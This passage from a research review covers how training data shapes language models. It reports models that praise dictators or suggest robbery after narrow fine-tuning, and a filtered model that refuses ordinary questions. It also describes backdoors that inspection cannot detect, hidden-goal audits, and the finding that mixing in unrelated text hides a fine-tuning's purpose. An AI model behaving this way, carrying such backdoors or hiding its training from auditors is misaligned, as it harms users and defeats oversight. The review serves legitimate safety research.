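| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the pages rated safest | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of mildly harmful pages | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus articles explaining why the requests are wrong | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags, used to steer the output | 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues took these measurements after fine-tuning the models on school mathematics. Before that step, safety training had made all their models look about equally safe. Their explanation for the second row is that a model can't learn how to respond to harmful material it never sees. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, by several of the same researchers, similarly found that before any post-training, the model pretrained only on safe text was the least safe of the four it compared.

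The method in the last row depends on whoever runs the model to apply it. During training, a marker flags harmful passages. When the model writes, the software drops the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to that marker. Anyone who downloads the weights can skip this step. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked some of Maini and colleagues' models and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist further training better than the unfiltered ones.

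Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text on purpose. They trained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, which made up 0% to 25% of the total. As expected, more 4chan text made the models more toxic before any attempt to remove the toxicity, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove.

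Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A network has more concepts than dimensions in its internal activity, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of a concept $i$ by its largest overlap with any other:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length one. Suppose that toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medical language. Pushing the activity 10 units away from toxicity also shifts it 8 units along the medical direction, which damages harmless answers. With an overlap of 0.3, the side effect is only 3 units. In a toy network, concepts with little training data had the highest entanglement, and more data brought it down.

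In the language models, Li and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could detect toxic text from individual internal parts. When 4chan text made up 25% of the training data, average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher than with none, but the classifier was especially accurate on more of the parts. They then pushed the activity of the 30 best parts away from toxicity. After this steering, models trained on some toxic text were less toxic than models trained on none, up to a point. Li and colleagues call 25% exaggerated and don't recommend it.

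This helps a company that runs its own model and can steer every answer. If the weights are public, it could make safety worse, because a user who leaves out the steering gets the more toxic model.

### Which harms filtering suits

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these results. Precise knowledge comes from a few documents, and a model that hasn't seen them can't guess it. Being rude or complying with harmful requests takes no precise knowledge, so a model can still do either after the examples are removed, and it may need examples to recognise what to avoid.

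Rathi and Radford's work on refusals supports the distinction. After the same refusal training, the model with hidden tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, despite knowing no medicine, and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the model with hidden tokens only had to tell unfamiliar material from familiar material. This skill is crude, and their filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

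In Tice and colleagues' experiment, filtering out writing about AI did reduce misaligned choices, though adding good examples reduced them more. Finding the right documents to remove for a given behaviour is also difficult. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* used attribution methods to rank 25,000 fine-tuning documents by their influence on various behaviours. Retraining without the top 10% worked no better than retraining without a random 10%, except when the behaviour was refusal.

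Filtering therefore works best for specialised technical knowledge that few users need, that is found in a small, recognisable part of the corpus, and that an attacker would struggle to collect. It is a poor way to reduce toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, because showing a model how to respond has worked better. It also offers little lasting protection when the removed data are public, as with viral proteins. Software security is probably a bad candidate too, since programmers learn to fix flaws from much the same text that teaches others to exploit them.

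## Whether reading the documents shows what a model will learn

Developers who filter a corpus assume that a person or a classifier can tell what a model will learn from a document. This assumption is fair for a page of virology, but it has repeatedly failed for a model's character and preferences. The best-known failure came when researchers trained a model on flawed computer code.

### Flawed code and bad advice

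In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for a Python program and the assistant supplies one with a security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The team called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48. The 6% figure is probably the fairer estimate, because Betley's team had committed to those 48 questions in advance.

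In the control experiment, the code was the same but the user asked for it for use in a security course, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. Someone who read only the code could not tell the two datasets apart, and even someone who also read the requests would be unlikely to guess that only one of the datasets would teach a model to praise dictators.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training data without code. The OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when trained on every set of wrong answers, but no set of correct ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting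 a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, such as telling people never to see a doctor. This is a problem for anyone who relies on spotting errors. Part of the difference may come from the grading, because models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the team counted as incoherent and replaced with new samples.

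The effect also appeared when the team supplied no bad text to read. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model wrote all the answers itself, so the team's only harmful input was the scoring rule.

Results from open models are less consistent. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on both versions of the code. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the insecure version and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational one, so the control was no less misaligned. Nadaf also cites research that largely failed to reproduce emergent misalignment across open models. The educational framing clearly mattered for GPT-4o, but its effect hasn't yet been shown to generalize to other models.

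### Evidence about an author, or a by-product of training

There are two main explanations of why a lesson about code changes answers about politics. On the first, the model treats its training data as evidence about who wrote them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that the assistant it is imitating is malicious, and that a malicious assistant is five times as likely as a careful one to hand over a flawed program. Each example multiplies the odds by five. After six examples they are

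$$\frac{5^6}{10{,}000} \approx 1.56,$$

which is a probability of about 61%. The malicious character then answers every question, whatever the subject. But if the user asked for flawed code to teach with, a careful assistant would supply it just as readily. Each example then multiplies the odds by one, and the model's estimate stays where it was.

Under the second explanation, the breadth is a by-product of optimisation and involves no inference about an author. Training changes whichever weights make flawed code more likely, and some of those weights also affect answers on other subjects.

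Wang and colleagues found support for the first explanation inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activity as it processed pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on wrong answers, then shifted the model's activity along each one to see how its behaviour changed. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the toxic persona, responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Shifting the original GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers, and shifting the misaligned models away from it suppressed them. Several other features that had this effect respond to sarcasm. The written reasoning of some o3-mini models rewarded for wrong answers also contained references to a "bad boy persona".

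Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the ones likely to give such answers. Which web documents those characters come from is a separate question. Other research fits this account. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models absorbed more from sources that their training data had shown to be reliable, so models do seem to distinguish between sources. According to *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), describing a bad trait in the prompt during training can make the trait less common elsewhere, much as the security course did. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sycophantic and fabricating characters trained in one subject carried over strongly to others, while an evil character carried over less.

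Nadaf looked for a shared persona before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in the model's activity reflected the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional activity that best summarised this difference. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sets for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random sets. Nadaf then removed these shared directions during fine-tuning, or added them to a model that had no such fine-tuning.

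| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same, with the persona directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Same, with random directions removed | 27.5% |
| Not fine-tuned, persona directions added (strongest usable dose) | 45.4% |
| Not fine-tuned, random direction added | 0% |

This is strong evidence that these directions can produce broad misalignment in this model, but weaker evidence for the first explanation. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the procedure may have removed its ability to play any bad character. The second explanation also allows for existing directions that affect many subjects at once.

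At the first training step, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than the educational version did, as the first explanation predicts. But the gap was only about 7% of the push the two datasets shared, and ordinary chat data pushed in the same direction at least as strongly. Nadaf also spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects, which should make the data better evidence about whoever wrote it. The share of misaligned answers rose from an average of 15.4% for single subjects to 26.9%, but the difference could be due to chance. Nadaf favours the first explanation but concedes that much of the drift under fine-tuning has nothing to do with intent. It is also unclear where the directions came from, because the model had already been through post-training.

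### Facts that no document states

A model can also combine documents into a conclusion that none of them contains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five hidden cities, which had names such as "City 50337", with about 5,000 examples for each hidden city. One distance places a hidden city somewhere on a circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third can decide between them. The team used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. They also added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to memorised figures.

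When asked which city "City 50337" was, the fine-tuned models gave the right answer (Paris, for example) 56% of the time on average. They could also use the answer to identify local food, giving the correct option an average probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The models did much better than a baseline in which the team asked the same questions about the other code names, to check whether the models tended to answer "Paris" regardless of the code name.

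A second task trained models on single coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models seldom named the right figure, but those trained on the 80% coin gave that figure a higher probability. The team used these probabilities to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly.

Having a model read the documents first might not have revealed this. GPT-3.5 essentially failed at both tasks when given up to 200 relevant documents in its prompt. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the model couldn't reason step by step and fine-tuning used far more documents. Still, training taught the model something it couldn't work out from reading the documents in its prompt.

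Treutlein and colleagues thought that 2024 models were unlikely to reconstruct filtered-out dangerous knowledge in this way, because the models were unreliable even on simple tasks with specially built datasets. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the team gave to both, so this conclusion may not hold for current models.

In December 2025 Betley and colleagues showed that individually harmless facts can also change a model's persona. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of models trained on bird names from an earlier century, which sometimes adopted a persona from that century. A filter for false or harmful text would be unlikely to remove an old bird name. Someone who read a long list of these names might notice their age, but would still have to guess whether the model would learn old bird names or start behaving as if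 it lived in the past, because the data fit both.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Reading training data may not reveal what a model will learn from it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the lists, without the instruction about owls. The student developed the same preference for owls. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning.

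Hadley and Gultepe (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that other language models couldn't identify the trait when they examined the lists. They argue that the link between the lists and the trait is mostly accidental, rather than the result of hidden symbolism, such as a cat-lover's list with extra nines for a cat's nine lives. When they added random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student, the effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another, although noise should have obscured any meaningful association.

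Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the two models having the same starting weights. In a simplified version, call those weights $\theta$, and suppose that learning to love owls changed the teacher's weights to $\theta+\delta$. Let the matrix $J$ give the change in a model's outputs for a small change in its weights. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and

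$$\delta\cdot(\eta J^{\top}J\delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The step therefore never points away from the change that made the teacher prefer owls, even if the input is a list of numbers. (This applies directly to a teacher that got its preference from fine-tuning, and the effect also occurs in that case.) If the student has different starting weights, $\delta$ no longer indicates which direction leads to the preference, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models. Shuffling the numbers across answers also sharply weakened the effect.

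### Is it an artefact of one training method?

Most experiments on open models, including Cloud and colleagues' own, did not adjust all the student's weights. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method that freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices, the rank $r$ limits how complicated the correction can be, and $\alpha$ sets its size.

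Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of this method. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, and it also depended on the system prompt. Without training on lists, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training at rank 32 with Qwen's default prompt, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when given the same prompt and 12.9% when given an empty one.

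Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found the effect only with low-rank training. They attribute it to a single direction in the model's activity. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its activity in that direction, and fine-tuning the student on the teacher's lists teaches it a similar shift. The explanation also predicts the failures for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, where adding the direction to an untrained model didn't change its favourite animal and the preference didn't transfer.

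The signal seems to lie in a small part of the data. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, by Schrodi and colleagues, traces it to the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) responds to the claim that LoRA is responsible for transfer. The researchers used small models whose starting weights, training text and training order they could vary separately. They found transfer with full fine-tuning, and also between models that shared none of the three.

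| Change to the experiment | Evidence that it stops or weakens transfer | Evidence that transfer survives |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting all the student's weights | No effect (Nief and colleagues; Blank and colleagues) | Works in a Pythia model with 160 million weights (Tang and colleagues) |
| Plain gradient descent, with no separate scaling for each weight | Fails (Blank and colleagues) | Works with a much higher learning rate (Tang and colleagues) |
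| Different starting weights | No transfer (Cloud and colleagues) | Weak transfer (Tang and colleagues) |
| Destroying the order of the numbers | Sharply weaker (Cloud and colleagues) | How often each number occurs is enough for 40–92% of the effect in Pythia, 5–36% in OLMo (Tang and colleagues) |
| Using Llama 3.1 | No effect (Nief and colleagues) | Almost 100% preference (Hadley and Gultepe) |

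The claim that only LoRA produces the effect now looks too strong. Plain gradient descent needed a much higher learning rate, so a failed attempt at full fine-tuning may only mean that the settings were wrong. Nief and colleagues also acknowledge that the most consistent results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is secret. Their evidence that small changes can remove the effect is still valid.

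Traits can transfer between different models, but the effect is usually small. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more than any control student did, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in their starting weights and the order of their training text, 19% did, and the median rise was 0.8 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that had also damaged the student's language ability. On this evidence, OLMo 3, which was trained on answers from Qwen and DeepSeek models, is less likely to pick up its teachers' traits than a model trained on answers from an earlier version of itself. A trait can last through a series of models that each learn from the one before, since *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that it faded only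 slowly from one student to the next.

Nearly all of these experiments concern favourite animals, so they provide little evidence about how easily a dangerous disposition would spread. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often acquire related traits too, so a test for only the teacher's trait may miss part of what the student learned.

### What reading catches, and what it misses

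Reading the documents is a good way to find wrong advice and insecure code, and it doesn't have to catch every example. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures of good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong or 75% of the programs were insecure, though the team warns that smaller shares might also cause misalignment. A check that caught most of the errors would have prevented the misalignment in these mixtures, whereas a filter against planted backdoors has to catch nearly all of them. The misalignment was also easy to repair in this case, as fine-tuning the model on 120 secure programs almost eliminated the misaligned answers.

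How far a lesson will spread is much harder to tell from the text, but developers can take measurements from a model. In the same mixtures, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, a level at which tests of behaviour found nothing wrong. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that, for each pair of subjects, the amount of bad behaviour in the second rose with the amount learned in the first, along roughly the same line for different model families and sizes. If that holds more widely, a developer could measure the spread on a small model before training a large one.

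Lists of numbers need a different kind of check. Hadley and Gultepe computed the average change that a teacher's lists would make to the original model, without training it. This change correlated with the teacher's preference. The check worked for teachers whose preference the researchers had induced by pushing the model's activity in a known direction, so they knew what to look for. An auditor usually wouldn't have that information, and *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* points out that there is still no reliable way to predict which traits a training run will pass on.

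A student can acquire a preference that isn't in the text it trains on. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student continued passages of ordinary text, and the teacher supplied probabilities for every next token. Developers commonly use such probabilities to train smaller models. The researchers removed passages that mentioned the target animal, yet the student still acquired the preference, largely through the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names. When they moved the statements about the animal from the end of each of the teacher's training documents to the beginning, the teacher was about as biased but passed on much less of the bias. An auditor who wants to know what the student will learn therefore has reason to examine the teacher's training documents as well.

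## Whether the weights can be explained without the data

Researchers often cannot tell from training documents what a model will learn, so supporters of the weights-first view study the finished weights instead. But a weight is only a number, and researchers cannot interpret a neuron's activity of 0.7 until they know which inputs produce it. To find out, they run text through the model and look for a pattern. Their explanation can therefore depend on the text they chose to run through it, as well as on the text the model learned from.

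### One neuron, several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much the choice of text can matter. BERT is an older Google language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each position in the list as a neuron. To interpret a neuron, they ran a large set of sentences through BERT and read the ten that gave it the highest values. If those ten had something in common, the neuron seemed to detect it.

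They did this for neuron 221 with three sets of sentences.

| Text run through BERT | Sentences | Examples from the top of the list | Apparent meaning of the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Questions about the meaning of "Mad World" and other songs | Song titles |
| Wikipedia passages | 58,645 | A stadium plan announced on 16 June 2006, an air battle on 15 September 1940 | Historical events, or sentences that open with a date |
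| Online novels | 198,085 | One character takes a business card from a pocket, another a walkie-talkie from a coat | Taking out an object |

The weights were the same each time, but a researcher who stopped after the Quora questions would have had consistent evidence for calling this a song-title neuron, and one who used only Wikipedia would have had equally consistent evidence for another name.

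Neuron 221 wasn't unusual, since the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Two people read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was the top of a neuron's list or a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 14% of the random samples. The team also ranked sentences along random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, and both readers found patterns in 82% of those sets. A clear pattern is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a particular neuron to represent a concept.

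Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar content get similar numbers, so the ten that lie furthest in any direction are often neighbours and resemble each other, whatever the direction represents. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so a different group of neighbours comes out on top. (Some patterns existed only in the reader's mind, as the readers' disagreements suggest.)

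Some neurons did behave consistently. The team split each dataset into five groups by a neuron's value and counted how often common words appeared in each group. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a word, the word's frequency changed steadily across the groups in all four datasets. A steady trend would appear by chance in one dataset for 1 in 60 pairs, and in all four for about 1 in 13 million. But the words that showed this pattern most often included "can", "is" and "are", which are too common to reveal much about a concept.

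*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion is less likely for neurons that predict a specific next token, because they should do so in any context. Its examples for each neuron came from at least two sections of The Pile. The paper acknowledges that such a neuron might still respond most strongly in only one kind of text.

The obvious remedy is to test explanations on varied text, which doesn't have to be the text the model trained on. The BERT result therefore supports wide testing but doesn't prove that researchers need the corpus. Without the corpus, however, they can't be sure which kinds of text to include. If a model learned a good deal from Uyghur news sites and researchers don't test it with Uyghur text, they will mislabel a neuron that responds mainly to those sites.

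### Explanations that ignore what the model learned

An explanation can also fail because it would look the same if the model had learned something else, or nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests for this failure. They tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined how a network classified it.

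For the first test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7. They trained a new network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training pictures. It could only do this by memorising them, and on new pictures it did no better than guessing. They compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a method gives the same map for both networks, the map can't explain anything that depends on the relationship between pictures and labels. Adebayo and colleagues make the same point about CT scans, arguing that an explanation of a diagnosis doesn't explain it if the explanation stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random.

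The second test replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back one layer at a time. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps even when every weight was random. Simple gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. With some other methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible after much of the network had become random, although the scores had changed sign. Someone judging by eye could easily have accepted those maps. An edge detector, which has no training, produced images much like the maps from the methods that failed.

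Only the first test requires the training data. A researcher who has just the weights can still randomise them and catch many bad explanations.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the random-weights test on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the activity of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on the activity of copies of each model with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder. The score measured how well a language model, given only a feature's description, could tell which words had activated that feature.

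In the largest model, the trained and random versions scored about the same. The score separated them better in the smaller models. In a control where each word got a new random code each time it appeared, so that the model received no consistent input, the score fell almost to chance.

Text already has structure, so features can look meaningful even in a network that has learned nothing. Most words are rare, and a random network may preserve that pattern. For example, a feature active only on the word "chlorine" gets an accurate description and a high score, although the network has learned nothing about chlorine. The description is true of the text the researcher ran through the network but reveals nothing about training.

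One measurement by Heap and colleagues suggests that autoencoders do find something learned, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in the later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The standard score doesn't measure this difference.

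### What an autoencoder misses

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and made parts of the autoencoder random. On Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion weights), the partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. When the researchers used features to edit the model's answers, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

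One of the handicaps is milder than it sounds. It keeps each feature's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a random starting direction, where 1 means identical. A direction that satisfies this rule can still have a similarity of

$$\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$$

to a concept that the starting direction had nothing to do with. An autoencoder of this kind can therefore learn a good deal, and its high scores are weaker evidence against the scoring methods than those of a version with completely fixed random directions.

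The same researchers also tested autoencoders on artificial activity, which they generated from 3,200 known concepts so that they could check the results. About 20 concepts were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. All four types of autoencoder reproduced the activity fairly well, accounting for 71% of its variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the most frequent concepts and missed nearly all the rare ones.

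The text used to train an autoencoder determines how often each concept appears, so it probably also affects which features the autoencoder finds in a real model. An autoencoder trained on text with little chemistry could miss the feature for toxic gas, and a safety review based on it would miss that feature too. Reviewers who have the model's training corpus can check which subjects it covers and choose the autoencoder's text accordingly. If they don't have the corpus, they can still collect chemistry pages, but they have to identify chemistry as a relevant subject themselves.

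### Backdoors that inspection can't find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that no tool could overcome as long as its assumptions hold, although better tools might solve all the earlier problems. In the paper's example, a bank pays another company to train a program for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, so that a slight change to any application gets it approved. The bank can't detect the backdoor, even with the complete program and the training data.

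The program in their main example turns an application, written as a list of numbers $x$, into many features of the form

$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big).$$

Here $g_i$ is a list of random numbers, $b_i$ is a random shift, and $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. Training only sets how much each feature counts towards the decision. An honest company draws every $g_i$ at random, while a dishonest one first chooses a secret list $k$ and then generates each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $k$ to an application then moves every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every feature and turns a refusal into an approval. For example, a feature at $\cos 36^\circ \approx 0.81$ becomes $\cos 216^\circ \approx -0.81$.

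To anyone who doesn't know $k$, the lists look like random numbers. Distinguishing them from random numbers would require solving a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe no practical computer can solve this problem, and they use it as the basis for codes meant to withstand quantum computers.

The proof assumes that the lattice problem is as hard as cryptographers think, that the inspector has only a realistic amount of computing time, that the attacker controls the random numbers used in training, and that the program has a single hidden layer whose random numbers stay fixed once chosen. Language models don't meet the last condition, because training adjusts all their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor this well hidden would survive such training. They call the result a proof of concept and don't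 claim that any deployed model contains such a backdoor.

Their other construction works with any classifier but is less well hidden. It adds a component that checks each input for a valid digital signature, the kind of code that proves who sent a message. Someone reading the weights might notice this component but couldn't produce an input that triggers the backdoor. They also showed how to make this backdoor survive further training.

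This limit doesn't favour the joint view over the weights-first view. In the loan example, the company can train on exactly the data the bank specified, and the data contain no sign of the backdoor. The bank would do better to supply the random numbers itself, or to demand proof that the company generated them honestly. It can also weaken a backdoor without finding it, by adding random noise to each application several times and averaging the decisions. This works only if the noise is large compared with the secret change.

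This changes when an attacker has to work through the data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only choose the response to each training input. The attacker's training run uses labelled examples to produce a model that distinguishes triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the run and get a model that does the same. If the original backdoor misses 5% of triggers and fires on 1% of other inputs, the same procedure gives the defender a rule that is wrong on at most 5% of inputs. So a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to plant.

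Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights are consistent with the argument. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. With a cryptographically hard secret, neither did better than chance.

However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which are usually the hardest thing to get. Kaneko's result is also about working out a trigger rule, and doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a backdoor. Someone with the poisoned training set already has the attacker's examples, though they may be mixed in with millions of others. Access to the data is therefore a real advantage against backdoors planted through it.

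### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

The best evidence for studying the weights alone comes from models given a little extra training, called fine-tuning, on one subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified the subject without looking at the training data, but they needed the model as it was before fine-tuning.

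They ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through both versions of the model. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in activity at the middle layer:

$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \big(h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}\big),$$

where $h_j$ is the model's activity at token $j$. They interpreted this difference in two ways. One was to have the model convert it into the words most closely related to it. The other was to magnify it and add it to the model's activity while the model answered everyday requests. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the most probable word was "Culinary". When the researchers asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the altered model began writing out a method for baking a cake.

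They then gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. The test covered 33 models: 20 with planted false facts, six with emergent misalignment, six that hid a secret word as part of a game, and one that had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers. Another model graded GPT-5's descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant the general idea was right, and 4 or more meant that GPT-5 had also identified specific details.

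| What GPT-5 had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activity differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activity differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

GPT-5 identified the love of cats without asking the model anything. Language models that read such lists of numbers had failed to identify the trait behind them, so in this case the network was more informative than its training data. However, the test included only one such model, because the researchers knew of no other open model that had reliably acquired its intended preference.

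These traces are probably much clearer than those in a commercial model. Minder and colleagues think that a model fine-tuned on a single subject overfits. They think it keeps that subject slightly active all the time because this always helps with the training examples. In support of this, removing the difference made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning text. In two of the three models tested, it also made them better at predicting ordinary text.

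Mixing unrelated web text into the fine-tuning data made the traces much fainter. One web document for every ten fine-tuning documents had a substantial effect, and with equal amounts GPT-5's average grade no longer rose above 2. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Someone who wanted to hide the purpose of a fine-tuning run could therefore mix in unrelated text. However, this also made the models learn the false facts less well, and one small Llama model lost much of them.

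### Comparing a model before and after training

Other methods also compare two versions of a model. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on both versions at once, so researchers can identify the features that exist in only one. In another method, researchers take an autoencoder trained on the original model, continue training it on the fine-tuned model and record which features change.

In 2025 Aranguri and McGrath exaggerated the difference between two models' outputs in order to find rare behaviour. If $\ell$ stands for the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens, one can sample from

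$$\ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}),$$

where a larger $\alpha$ exaggerates more. Suppose fine-tuning raised the odds of a dangerous reply from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. A tester would need thousands of attempts to see it. With $\alpha = 3$, the same tenfold increase applies three more times, and the odds become 1 to 10.

Comparing a model with its earlier version partly makes up for the missing data, because the later training didn't cause anything the earlier version already had. The comparison works well for fine-tuning, since developers of open models often release the versions from before and after it. It is much less useful for pretraining, which starts from a network of random numbers, so nearly everything in the trained model is new. The disputes about skewed text and dispositions learned from the corpus mostly concern pretraining, so the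 comparison can't settle them.

### What an audit would have to compare

Researchers have begun to test whether auditors can find a fault deliberately put into a model. Minder and colleagues cite a 2025 project in which Bricken and colleagues built AI agents for this task, and the agents uncovered a hidden goal in a language model. Such a success shows that an audit can work, at least when somebody knows there is a fault to find. It doesn't by itself show how much of the success came from the weights and how much would have come from the training data.

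Minder and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation, because no auditor received the fine-tuning documents. It compares an auditor who has the activity differences with one who can only question the model, and it shows that seeing inside the model helps a great deal. To measure how much each kind of access helps, researchers would need four groups working on the same models for the same length of time: one that can only question the model, and three that can also use the documents, the weights, or both.

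Whether the weights can be explained without the data probably depends on the fault. An auditor with the documents about baking would see the subject at once and might need only minutes to list the false facts. The lists of numbers would be nearly useless to that auditor, whereas the activity differences revealed the model's preference. With insecure code, the flaws are visible in the documents, but the model's praise for dictators is not. Features such as the toxic persona show that the model's character changed, but not which programs caused the change.

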